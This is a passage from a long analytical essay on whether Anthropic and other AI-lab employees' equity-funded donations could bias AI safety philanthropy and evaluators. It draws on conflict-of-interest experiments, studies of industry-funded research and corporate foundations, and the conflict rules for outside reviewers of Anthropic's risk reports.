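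The students showed a clear bias with only a few dollars each at stake, so even small sums can distort judgment. But a lawsuit has two opposing sides and one sum of money to divide. A donor choosing between interpretability and theoretical alignment work has no opponent, and neither choice has an obvious effect on her wealth. The bargaining results apply more directly to questions on which her employer and its critics want opposite things, such as a halt to AI development.

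### Disclosing a conflict

Most named donors from the labs don't hide their employer. When Evan Hubinger recommended Timaeus on Manifund, readers could easily find out that he worked at Anthropic and allow for any bias, though it is less clear whether they would allow for enough.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test how pay and disclosure affect advice. One student glimpsed a jar from a distance and had to estimate its value, with advice from another student who had examined it closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they were paid for accurate estimates and about $20 when they were paid for high ones. The latter figure rose to about $24 when the estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest.

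The estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their own guesses rose from about $17 to $18 and became less accurate. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found two reasons for the advisers' behavior. Some exaggerated strategically because they expected the estimators to discount whatever they said. Others felt less guilty about misleading the estimators once they had been warned, an effect known as *moral licensing*.

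Later experiments have not all found this effect. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that real-world conditions such as feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm in some studies. They argue that disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Their objection is reasonable, although Cain helped run the original study and so has some stake in defending it.

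In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputations to the coin-jar experiment, which makes it more like a small field where everyone knows each other. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Reputation may restrain lab staff less than it restrained the students, because their advice takes much longer to check. An experimenter can count the coins in the jar, but a funder who backs an approach to alignment may wait ten years to learn whether it helped, and may never be sure. On the other hand, lab donors usually believe in what they recommend and put their own money into it, which the coin-jar advisers didn't. Disclosure matters only when donors are trying to influence other funders, not when they privately decide what to do with their own shares.

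### How far small stakes can tell us about fortunes

The Israeli portfolios were worth roughly a day's average pay, while an early Anthropic employee may hold stock worth many years of salary. We can't scale up the experimental effect in proportion to the stake, because a 6-point shift for $100 would imply a 600,000-point shift for $10 million. The similar results for $50 and $100 also suggest that the amount mattered little, at least within that narrow range.

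A large stake could affect political views differently from a small one. Jha and Shayo say their results don't rule out a direct incentive when people have more money at risk. A $100 portfolio can make people curious about the economy, but it is too small to buy a house or let them retire. If fear of losing a fortune affects people's opinions, an experiment with a day's pay at stake would not detect it.

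The effect may also be smaller than the size of the fortunes suggests. A person with $50 million can lose 10% without living any differently, and many lab staff have pledged a large part of their shares to charity. If the effect comes mostly from paying attention to the company, it may have reached its limit before anyone owned shares.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that owning assets and taking sides can change sincere judgments, but we can't infer much from them about the size of the effect on lab staff. If Anthropic donors showed a 10-point lean, the experiments wouldn't establish whether the shares caused most of it or hardly any.

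### A stake that charity shares

A matched pledge can leave charity with more riding on the share price than the donor has. Suppose an Anthropic employee keeps 100,000 shares and pledges another 100,000, which the company matches 3-to-1. Charity will receive 400,000 shares. At $88 a share, which values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall costs $8.80 a share:

employee's loss = 100,000 × $8.80 = $0.88 million

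charity's loss = 400,000 × $8.80 = $3.52 million

Even a wholly altruistic employee therefore has a reason to protect the share price. At the 1-to-1 rate, charity would receive 200,000 shares and lose $1.76 million, which is still twice her own loss.

Her motive becomes much stronger if she also cares about her colleagues' gifts, since the same 10% fall would reduce the estimated staff pledges and match by about $7 billion. If she donated to a campaign for a law that would cause such a fall, and her gift raised the law's chance of passing by one in 10,000, the expected cost would be $88 to her own wealth and about $700,000 to all the charities. An altruistic employee might therefore worry a lot about an effect on the share price that a selfish one could ignore.

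That argument assumes she values all the charities her colleagues will support, which is unlikely. It also leaves out the law's benefits, which could easily outweigh $7 billion in lost donations if she thinks the law would noticeably reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Altruism gives her a reason to care about the share price, but that alone isn't a reason to oppose regulation. Her altruism also makes the question harder to think about clearly, because protecting the company's value can feel like doing good for the world.

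She would struggle to tell how much any law affected the price. The stock fell more than 10% on its second day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). It later gained about 32% within a week and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (*Anthropic Aktie*, 2026). At that price, the losses in the example would be $1.21 million for the employee and $4.84 million for charity. Because the price moves this much, she has to guess what a law would cost, and the bargaining experiments suggest that such guesses tend to favor the person making them.

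The shared stake ends when the charity or donor-advised fund sells its shares. If the fund puts the proceeds into a broad index, later changes in Anthropic's share price will barely affect the donor's giving. The employee may still own her other 100,000 shares, so she would still have a personal motive after the charitable one had mostly gone. Comparing donors whose funds sold early with donors whose funds kept their shares could help separate the two motives, provided the donors' views about the company didn't influence when they chose to sell.

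### Following the same donors over time

The clearest way to separate the four causes would be to track what the same people give to before they join a lab, while they hold shares, after they sell them and after they leave. Each cause would produce a different pattern of giving.

| Cause | Before joining | While holding shares | After selling, still employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
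| Selection | Lean already present | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Learning on the job | No lean | Lean grows | Lean remains | Lean mostly remains |
| Colleagues | No lean | Lean grows | Lean remains | Lean may fade |
| Shares, through self-interest | No lean | Lean grows | Lean fades | Lean stays low |
| Shares, through attention | No lean | Lean grows | Lean may remain | Lean may remain |

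The last row, which comes from the Israeli experiment, is the biggest problem for the design. If owning shares changes people's beliefs and those beliefs last after they no longer own the shares, the pattern will look the same as if they had learned from their work. The study would need a comparison group that does similar work but owns no equity in the lab, such as nonprofit researchers who regularly test its models. If their views change in the same way, the shares are probably not the cause.

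The study would also need to follow people who received a job offer and turned it down. AI safety changes quickly, and an outsider might move toward interpretability because the tools improved. Comparing the people who joined with those who declined would account for some of the change that affects both groups, though the groups may have differed from the start.

Actual gifts may be too small or irregular to compare, especially before people become rich. Researchers could repeat an anonymous survey every year and give each participant a real $1,000 to divide among the safety agendas. This would measure preferences on the same scale before and after participants become rich. But people might choose more carefully, or more cautiously, with $10 million of their own money.

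People also choose when to sell, and those who have lost faith in a lab may sell first. Their giving would then change around the time of the sale even if owning shares had no effect on it. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing people according to when they were allowed to sell. For example, Anthropic's 2025 buyback excluded staff with less than two years' service, so some employees could sell part of their holdings while colleagues who had joined a few weeks later could not.

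Researchers could also compare staff who received offers just before and just after May 2024, when the equity match for new staff fell. The two groups probably had similar views when they joined, but each share the earlier group pledges ties about twice as much charitable money to the share price. If the shared stake matters, the earlier group should be more reluctant to support policies that could lower the price. The higher match also gives that group more reason to choose matched charities over advocacy groups, so researchers would have to ask about policies as well as gifts.

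Small samples would limit any of these studies. Jha and Shayo needed more than 1,300 people to detect shifts of 4 to 6 points. Giving What We Can might be able to supply donation histories, with permission, for the 60 or so current and former Anthropic staff known to have signed its pledge, but a simple percentage based on 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 points. A before-and-after study of that group could detect a large change in what people support, but would probably miss a lean of the size the Manifund grants suggested when Forethought was excluded.

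## Studies of industry-linked philanthropy and research funding

Nobody has yet tracked lab donors over time, but researchers have spent decades studying whether money from drug, tobacco and food companies changes which questions scientists investigate, what results they publish and what nonprofits tell the government. Critics who compare lab donors with these companies rely on that research, most of which concerns companies and their foundations rather than employees giving away their own money.

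### Which questions get studied

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how corporate sponsorship affects the choice of research topics. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by funder and found that companies tend to fund research on things they can sell. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), drug and device makers mostly fund research on drugs and devices. Food companies prefer to study single nutrients over whole diets, because they can add a nutrient to a manufactured product and advertise it as healthy.

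Seven more studies offer better evidence of motive because they drew on internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. These companies planned research to support their policy positions and protect themselves from lawsuits, then promoted their preferred topics through conferences and committees that included outsiders. The last 10 studies were based on researchers' accounts of their experiences. Researchers with industry funding tended to move toward applied work with commercial uses, and they tended to view industry's role more favorably than researchers without it.

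Coca-Cola's funding of obesity research is probably the closest parallel to lab donors. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri's team, in which 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry were about physical inactivity and only 10% were about highly processed foods. Coca-Cola could accept that obesity was a serious problem and still steer attention toward a cause other than soda. An Anthropic employee can likewise believe that AI is very dangerous and fund interpretability research, which doesn't require the company to stop anything. The researchers she funds could do honest, useful work, as many exercise scientists do, and the harm would come from the other questions left unstudied.

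The 40% figure comes from a narrow sample, because only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research center run by Mars had published enough detail about their projects to analyze. Studies that compare topics by sponsor also have trouble telling whether, for example, a company persuaded a nutritionist to study exercise or funded one who already did. Either way, the grant changes the field, because the nutritionist who receives it can hire more people and publish more papers.

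Researchers disagree about how far industry money shifts academic research as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found a bias toward companies' needs and others found little change. It criticizes both sets of studies for relying on interviews and case studies, since scientists may not notice what influences them. It also criticizes them for looking only at direct ties, since companies may influence scientists they have never paid.

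Indirect influence of this kind would make it harder to interpret any preference among lab donors for their employers' approach. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it specializes in evaluations, which Anthropic recommends. A nonprofit's agenda can therefore resemble a lab's without any gift from the lab. The labs' papers, models and job offers could also influence other donors, so comparing them with lab donors would understate any such preference.

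### What results the studies report

Sponsors may also affect the results researchers publish. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

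Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. They rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first finding and low for the second. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also matched the studies' results less often.

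Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference, since the industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks and better on *blinding* (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But a company can run a careful trial and still choose an easy comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug.

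Companies may also pay for trials only when they already expect the drug to work, much as a donor might fund people who already agree with them. The Cochrane comparison can't rule this out. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* is a sharper test because it covers trials that compared statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, with each other. Among the industry-sponsored trials, the odds of a statistically significant result in favor of the tested drug were about 20 times higher when that drug's maker had paid for the trial, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 93. A general difference between companies and universities can't explain the gap, since all of these trials had industry sponsors, but a company could still have avoided trials that it expected to lose.

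More recent trials show a smaller gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favored the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, but the trials funded only by industry were only about 15% more likely to get a favorable result.

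The pattern reversed in a set of preclinical studies, which test drugs before human trials. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports an estimated effect of 1.99 in studies without industry funding, compared with 0.73 in studies funded only by industry and 0.67 in those with mixed funding. The industry-only group contained just three studies, so the exact numbers don't mean much. One plausible reason is that overly optimistic early results can lead a company to waste money on expensive human trials, while an academic may benefit more from a striking result.

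A lab donor's preference for good news may also depend on how people will use the research. If she funds interpretability to find out whether a powerful model is safe, a falsely reassuring answer could be disastrous for her and everyone else. But when her employer will show an evaluation she funds to regulators or customers, a favorable result is worth money to the company.

Drug companies often design the trials they pay for and employ some of the authors. A donor enriched by Anthropic or OpenAI equity who gives to an independent nonprofit usually does neither, and so has less control over the research. Effect sizes from studies of drug company funding are therefore a poor guide to bias in research that these donors fund. They may be more relevant to the non-philanthropic research that Anthropic and OpenAI conduct on their own models.

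### Nonprofits that comment alongside their donors

US agencies must usually publish proposed regulations and invite public comment before finalizing them. A regulator may give more weight to a company's argument if a charity with no apparent stake makes it too. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied whether companies' charitable gifts help produce such support. They combined comments filed between 2003 and 2016 with tax records from the foundations of large US companies, and checked whether nonprofits were more likely to comment on the same rules as a company after the company's foundation gave them money.

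The study tested for like-minded giving with progressively stricter comparisons. The table shows how much more often a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule in the year of a gift or the year after. The average rate for all pairs was 0.175% a year.

| Comparison | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All pairs, allowing for the year | 1.17 |
| Also allowing for how active each company and nonprofit is overall | 0.73 |
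| Each pair compared with its own record in other years | 0.13 |
| Also allowing each company's and nonprofit's activity to vary by year | 0.08 |

Almost nine-tenths of the original association disappears when each company and nonprofit pair is compared only with itself, in years with and without a gift. Companies mostly give to nonprofits that already have reasons to comment on the same rules, such as a drug company's foundation giving to medical charities. The remaining increase of 0.13 points is still a 76% rise over the average. This estimate could understate the effect of long relationships, because a pair with a gift every year has no year without a gift to compare against.

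The timing suggests that the gifts matter. In the strictest version of the test, gifts made after the comment period were not associated with joint commenting. We would expect an association if companies and nonprofits had simply become interested in the same issue around the same time. But a company could still notice that a nonprofit was about to take its side and give it money just beforehand.

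The evidence that gifts change what nonprofits write is much weaker. After a gift, the wording of a nonprofit's comments moved closer to the company's by about 6% of a standard deviation, which is only borderline significant. Bertrand and colleagues also measured how negative each comment was, to check whether nonprofits were using the company's vocabulary to argue against it. They found no sign of this, but the tone of the nonprofits' and companies' comments didn't become more similar either.

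The researchers therefore say that nonprofits may be taking positions in return for money, or companies may be helping nonprofits that already agree with them to speak up. The second possibility is more innocent, but it can still mislead a regulator who thinks the two comments are independent. When a recent recipient of a company's donations commented on the same rule as the company, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. The agency also named the company about a third more often, though this was true only of agencies that usually name commenters.

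Some individual cases look much more like attempts to buy influence. Save the Children campaigned for soda taxes in several parts of the US, but dropped the campaign in 2010 after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009. Peabody Coal stopped funding the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, after the branch criticized coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. The company reportedly said it gave money only to its "friends". These cases became public because they were embarrassing, so they can't show how common such behavior is.

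Research and policy groups, which include most AI safety nonprofits, may be harder to influence. They were more likely than other nonprofits to comment on regulations, but a gift had less effect on whether they commented. The difference in the gift's effect was at best marginally significant, so it is only mildly reassuring.

A similar study of AI safety groups would compare their comments on AI rules before and after their first large gifts from lab donors. The secrecy of donor-advised funds would make this difficult, and the comparison would miss any softening that happened before the money arrived. Anthropic's staff have announced their intentions well in advance, so a nonprofit that hopes for a grant in 2027 already has a reason to avoid offending them.

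### Charity aimed at politicians

Companies also seem to use charity to please members of Congress. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, examined whether corporate foundations gave more in a legislator's district when the legislator joined committees that handled the company's lobbying issues. They compared each foundation's giving to the same district over time. Any preference a foundation had for a city or its representative's views wouldn't normally change just because the representative changed committees.

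Giving rose with the legislator's importance to the company and fell temporarily when a more junior legislator replaced one who had left Congress. Charities with a politician on the board were also more than four times as likely to receive corporate foundation money as comparable charities.

To estimate how much of this giving was political, the researchers used companies' PAC contributions as a benchmark, on the assumption that these are entirely political. A 10% increase in the number of relevant issues a legislator handled went with about 6.4% more PAC money and 0.4% more charity:

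political share of charity = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3%

If this share held for all corporate giving in 2014, it would amount to about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave candidates in a year. The share could be as high as 15.9% under other versions of the model, which would still leave most corporate charity with no demonstrated political purpose.

This finding has little bearing on most lab donors. A software engineer at Anthropic has nothing to lobby a congressional committee for and gains little from pleasing its members. A co-founder who helps run the company might have reason to please them, so the gift to Trump Accounts that Scott Bessent predicted would be worth checking for political motives.

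### Foundations that own a company's shares

Many lab donors' charitable funds will hold large amounts of Anthropic stock, at least until the lock-up ends, and some older foundations have similar ties to one company. In *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011) examined the investments, board members and grants of five large American foundations that fund global health. The W. K. Kellogg Foundation held about $4.1 billion of stock in Kellogg, the cereal and snack company; its total assets two years earlier were about $7.6 billion. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's main reported holding was more than $800 million of stock in the drug company Johnson & Johnson.

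The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation has done a lot to reduce smoking, and Johnson & Johnson sells products that help people quit. Some people have served on both boards. But smoking kills so many people that a foundation with no shares in any company might have chosen the same cause. Similarly, if lab donors choose a cause that helps the company, such as interpretability, that isn't enough to show that they chose it for that reason.

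The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held large stakes in Coca-Cola and McDonald's and spent less than 3% of its global health money on chronic diseases such as diabetes, which sugary drinks can make more likely. *Corporate practices and health* contrasts the foundation's food investments with the low priority it gave these diseases. But Stuckler and colleagues mention that the World Bank and national aid agencies were also criticized for spending under 3% on chronic diseases, and those institutions don't depend on an endowment of food company shares. If other donors give about the same share, the foundation favors chronic disease less than they do by little, if at all.

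One of the foundation's grants was more directly connected to its investments. It gave $7.5 million to a program that helped mango and passion fruit farmers sell to Coca-Cola, which contributed $3 million. Coca-Cola stood to gain suppliers and the farmers stood to gain a customer, so either motive could explain this grant too. Stuckler and colleagues acknowledge that they could trace money and board memberships but couldn't show that these ties caused any decision.

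Bill Gates's beliefs may have influenced his foundation's close work with drug companies more than its shares in them did. *Corporate practices and health* mentions his view that patents drive medical innovation, which critics connect to that work. Gates made his fortune in software, which also relies on intellectual property, and he could still hold that view if the endowment sold all its drug company shares. Donors from Anthropic and OpenAI may likewise keep their views on AI safety after selling their equity.

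The OpenAI Foundation resembles these institutions more than any lab donor does, because its wealth is a stake in the company it oversees. Its "AI resilience" program would suit a study like Stuckler's, which should also include a comparison group of foundations that own no AI shares.

### How far the comparison holds for individual donors

Lab donors are hard to compare to companies mainly because an individual captures very little of the benefit to the company. Suppose a $1 million gift to a research group raises Anthropic's value by $10 million. If Anthropic made the gift, it would come out $9 million ahead. If an employee with $50 million of stock made it, their stock would rise by only about $333 at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. Even a co-founder with a seventh of the founders' combined holding would see a rise of only about $140,000, so a selfish donor would keep the $1 million.

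Lab donors therefore have little reason to use charity the way Mobil's foundation did. *Hall of Mirrors* describes a leaked 1993 budget document in which most of the foundation's proposed grants came with a paragraph on "Benefits to Mobil". In one entry, the foundation praised a research center for influencing clean air legislation. A donor's concern for her colleagues' pledged shares could be a stronger motive than the $333, but it would not be a selfish one.

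Drug company employees would be a better comparison than the companies themselves. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the objection that such employees often donate to groups that criticize their industry. It replies that Anthropic's donors share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest, which could make their giving similar enough to reshape the field even if they don't all agree and some fund critics. This is plausible, and the regrantors on Manifund did often fund the same projects. But the drug industry studies can't confirm it, because they measure what companies fund, not what their employees support.

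The findings about research topics apply best to AI safety donors, since they don't depend on anyone being selfish. If many donors think interpretability is promising and few think theoretical work is, interpretability will grow faster, whether they formed that view at Anthropic or before joining. The effect could be larger than in medicine, where governments fund a great deal of research that companies ignore. Even a small part of what Anthropic staff have pledged would be a huge amount for a field the size of AI safety.

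The tobacco comparison fits less well because tobacco companies funded science to make their products look safer than they were, whereas Anthropic's leaders have repeatedly warned that AI could be catastrophic. An employee who funds research on how models might deceive people is drawing attention to a danger of her employer's product. The comparison better fits a gift meant to cast doubt on the need for regulation, and none of the named gifts to AI safety research appears to have that purpose.

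Evidence of bad intent would also be harder to find for lab donors than for tobacco companies. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, about an industry-funded study of secondhand smoke, notes that we know how the industry shaped its science only because millions of pages of internal documents became public. An employee who chooses a charity after talking to friends probably leaves no such record. We can therefore infer little about her motives from a lack of incriminating documents, and that lack is no reason to assume her motives are bad.

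Nonprofits may still become dependent on lab donors, even if the donors have no plan to control them. Peabody alone could punish the NAACP branch, but an AI safety group with 50 donors from Anthropic can risk annoying one of them. That protection disappears if all 50 take offense at the same criticism of the company, or if one co-founder provides most of the budget. Some donors might respond to good criticism by giving more, since many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. But a nonprofit's director can't know in advance which donors those are, and she needs donations to pay her staff.

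## Insight, conflict of interest and the rules meant to manage it

An Anthropic engineer who offers money to a nonprofit may know better than most foundations which safety work deserves funding. She also owns shares in a company that the nonprofit may one day need to criticize. Her knowledge and her shares come from the same job, so the nonprofit's director has to weigh the value of her insight against the risk of a conflict of interest.

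### What lab staff know

Leif Wenar, though usually a critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they work in it every day and know it better than anyone. He has less confidence in the advisory groups that help such donors choose charities in fields they don't know.

Some of what staff know never becomes public. Holden Karnofsky gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. When the company adopted stricter protections against people using its models to make weapons, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Later, when colleagues wanted to change the filters or exempt someone from them, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the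 report's next update. Outsiders could read the report but couldn't see its influence on decisions. A donor who had seen that influence would have good reason to fund groups that press labs to publish more.

Staff also know which outside researchers do good work, and few people are paid to judge that. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators for technical safety, to which it gave more than $140 million that year. Even part-time advice from a few hundred lab researchers would add a lot.

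People who study AI from outside the companies building it expect to learn by joining one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he wrote about catastrophic risks from AI. He joined Anthropic in November 2025, partly to find out what his abstract plan for solving alignment was missing in practice.

Cases in which lab staff backed something early that later proved useful are harder to find. Anthropic employees' grants to Timaeus and Apollo Research through Manifund come closest. But the money Timaeus later attracted shows that funders liked its research and doesn't show that the research worked, and Apollo already had large outside funders when the employees contributed. Both examples come from a list of successes, so we don't know how many of the insiders' other choices produced nothing useful.

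### What the labs neglect

A charitable dollar does the most good when it funds work that nobody else would have paid for. If an interpretability tool saves Anthropic's researchers time, Anthropic can afford to pay for it. An engineer's knowledge of what her lab can use is a poor guide to what it neglects, because she sees little of the work it ignores.

A lab donor may at least know what her employer already covers. Lawrence Chan dropped his plan to study adversarial training after the labs began investing heavily in it, and someone inside a lab could have warned him sooner. A careful donor would use that knowledge to fund something else. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda's large grants to Forethought, whose research is far from the labs' daily work, suggest that some insiders do this.

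Judgments about policy are a harder test of insight. Around 2023, people in AI safety disagreed about whether to ask governments to slow AI down immediately or to get labs to promise safeguards that would apply once their models became dangerous, in the hope that laws would later require the same. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into the second plan, though another thought that figure was too high.

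Anthropic's scaling policy was a central part of that plan. The original version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. One commenter then conceded that the critics' view of these policies had held up better than the commenter's own. Karnofsky argued instead that governments had shown even less interest in an immediate pause. Each side can fairly say that the other's plan hadn't worked by then.

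Some of Karnofsky's reasons for the change rest on inside knowledge. He says the old commitments distorted the company's risk assessments every day, because admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have had drastic consequences. Outsiders can check some of his other claims, such as his argument that no fast-moving AI company could soon protect its models from the best-resourced governments. He cites a paper from the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of security wasn't yet possible.

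RAND's finding supports Karnofsky on what is feasible, but it doesn't show whether a company that can't reach that level of security should keep building more powerful models. His answer to that question affects billions of dollars of his wife's stock. One commenter was astonished that people had written such long replies to his post without mentioning the stock, and blamed LessWrong's custom of criticizing arguments rather than the people who make them. That custom probably improves most discussions, but it also discourages readers from raising a conflict of interest they all know about.

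### How critical groups could lose ground

Lab donors could weaken their employers' critics without meaning to. The Effective Altruism Forum essay that compared these donors with drug company employees describes how this might happen, without accusing anyone of bad faith.

Effective altruists decided early on that AI safety was one of the most important causes. Some of them took jobs at AI companies and became rich from their equity. They now give through funds and advisers that the same movement built, and some of the money goes to groups that evaluate those companies. If most of the donors like evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy work, groups that do these things will grow, while a group that wants Anthropic to stop will stay about the same size, even without anyone threatening it.

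The writer thinks that donors have *captured* a nonprofit once their money weakens its ability to publish findings that would hurt them, even if it has no such findings yet. This is a reasonable worry, since a group that can't risk offending Anthropic will be least useful when Anthropic does something wrong. But this definition makes capture hard to detect, because a captured evaluator and an independent one would publish the same report about a safe model.

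Donors would struggle to notice a bias toward their employer's approach in themselves. An employee who gradually adopts her colleagues' idea of good safety research will feel that she is learning, and she may be right. In global health, she could check her beliefs against malaria deaths. But the catastrophes that AI safety work aims to prevent haven't happened, so funders mostly rely on expert opinion, and many of the experts work at labs or at groups that share donors with them.

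Another critic on the forum expects the donors to assume that researchers can solve alignment within a few years, that building more capable models helps them do it, and that research reduces the risk more than political campaigns do. A large influx of research money could help the field more than anything has so far if these assumptions are right, but it could do harm by reassuring lawmakers if they are wrong. Much of the dispute over the donors' bias is therefore about how hard alignment is.

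One reader pointed out that the essay had overlooked hiring. Anthropic attracts people who already believe in its approach, and the reader thought this probably mattered more than any change in their views after they joined. The writer agreed. A nonprofit critical of that approach would miss out on the money either way, but the remedy would differ. If employees held these views before they owned any stock, getting them to sell it wouldn't change where they give, and the field would need more donors from elsewhere.

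Those donors may appear. The writer mentions growing government spending on AI safety and new interest from large foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur. A more basic objection is that a gift to an interpretability group doesn't take a dollar away from PauseAI. Critics of the labs could have more money than ever and still make up a smaller share of the field. That would matter if the richer groups hired away the critics' best people or got most of lawmakers' attention, but it is a milder problem than losing funding.

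### Predictions for 2031

The essay includes predictions, which is unusual in arguments of this kind. If its writer is right, three things should happen within five years of March 2026:

- Money from Anthropic equity will make up more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on the most advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

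The writer promises to admit being wrong if more than half of the funding comes from outside the industry and if nonprofits' findings have led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The first prediction could come true very easily. Suppose all other funders together give AI safety nonprofits $500 million a year. The amount *x* that Anthropic equity would have to supply is:

*x* ÷ (*x* + $500 million) = 40%, so *x* = about $333 million

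That is about 0.5% of what the staff pledges and match were worth in late November 2026. The field could pass 40% just because Anthropic employees are rich and moderately generous. It would then depend heavily on them, but we still wouldn't know whether that had changed what anyone published. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety already came from a single source, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

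The second prediction is closer to the concern, but Anthropic's change of position has made it harder to test. The company now supports some binding limits, so a group that recommends mandatory evaluations could grow quickly on donations from Anthropic employees even if those employees favor their employer's approach. A better test would include only groups whose proposals Anthropic opposes. It would also have to account for the equity match, which favors research charities over advocacy groups regardless of donors' views.

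METR's budget is the weakest of the three tests because METR refuses money from some of the donors in question. Its budget could grow slowly even if every Anthropic employee wanted to contribute.

We would learn more by following the same nonprofits over time. If lab donors cut their gifts to a group in the year after it criticized their employer, while gifts from other donors held steady, that would be good evidence of pressure. Outsiders can't see most of this data because of donor-advised funds, but the nonprofits often know who their donors are. Each year, they could publish the total they received from each lab's staff without naming anyone.

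### Who can review Anthropic's risk reports

Evaluators are the hardest case, because their value depends on people believing them when they say a model is safe. Anthropic publishes a redacted report on its models' risks every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, from July 2026, outside reviewers may see an almost complete copy and publish their own assessment.

Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report covers a model that can greatly speed up AI research and the public version leaves out passages that readers would need to judge the risk for themselves. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, the power to request a review at any time, and the reviewers now need the trust's approval (Anthropic, 2026).

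A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people who carry out the review or anyone above them in the organization. Those people can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company either. Anthropic also says it will avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies.

These rules don't mention donations from Anthropic's employees. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its budget from these employees, through donor-advised funds that sold the shares before making the grants. It owns no Anthropic stock and the company pays it nothing, so it would seem to qualify. If the same employees gave it their shares directly and it kept them, it would have a financial interest and would not qualify, even though it would depend on the same people in both cases.

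In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that reviewers should have no connections that could create a real or apparent conflict, a higher standard than the written minimum. He thought this would be hard to meet because many employees have friends in AI safety and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best qualified to do the reviews. Government agencies could avoid these conflicts, but he doubted they would want to comment publicly on one company's practices. He still thought there were credible candidates. Version 3.4 of the policy, released more than four months later, didn't cover staff donations either. The trust could reject a reviewer because of such donations, but only if it knew about them.

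Anthropic has its own reason to prefer reviewers it is comfortable with. Karnofsky notes that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage, since the public would tend to believe the reviewer and the company couldn't easily reply without revealing confidential details. This concern is legitimate, but it also gives a nonprofit hoping to be chosen as a reviewer a reason to seem easy to work with, even if it takes no money from Anthropic's staff.

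An employee who wants her company to face tough outside review may therefore do more good by not funding the best evaluators, since her gift could disqualify them or make them less credible. Transformer quotes a forum user who warned that critics could portray groups with such donors as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Wenar is enthusiastic about insiders funding reform, but he also thinks that paying people to hold you accountable is inherently risky. He says companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability. One way to provide that accountability would be to charge every lab a mandatory fee and have the government choose the evaluators.

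### Joe Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he had to decide whether to accept its stock. He helps design Claude's character and the principles it should follow, and he might someday have to tell the company that a model isn't safe. He thinks that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He decided that, for the time being, he would take the equity if he stayed long enough to receive it.

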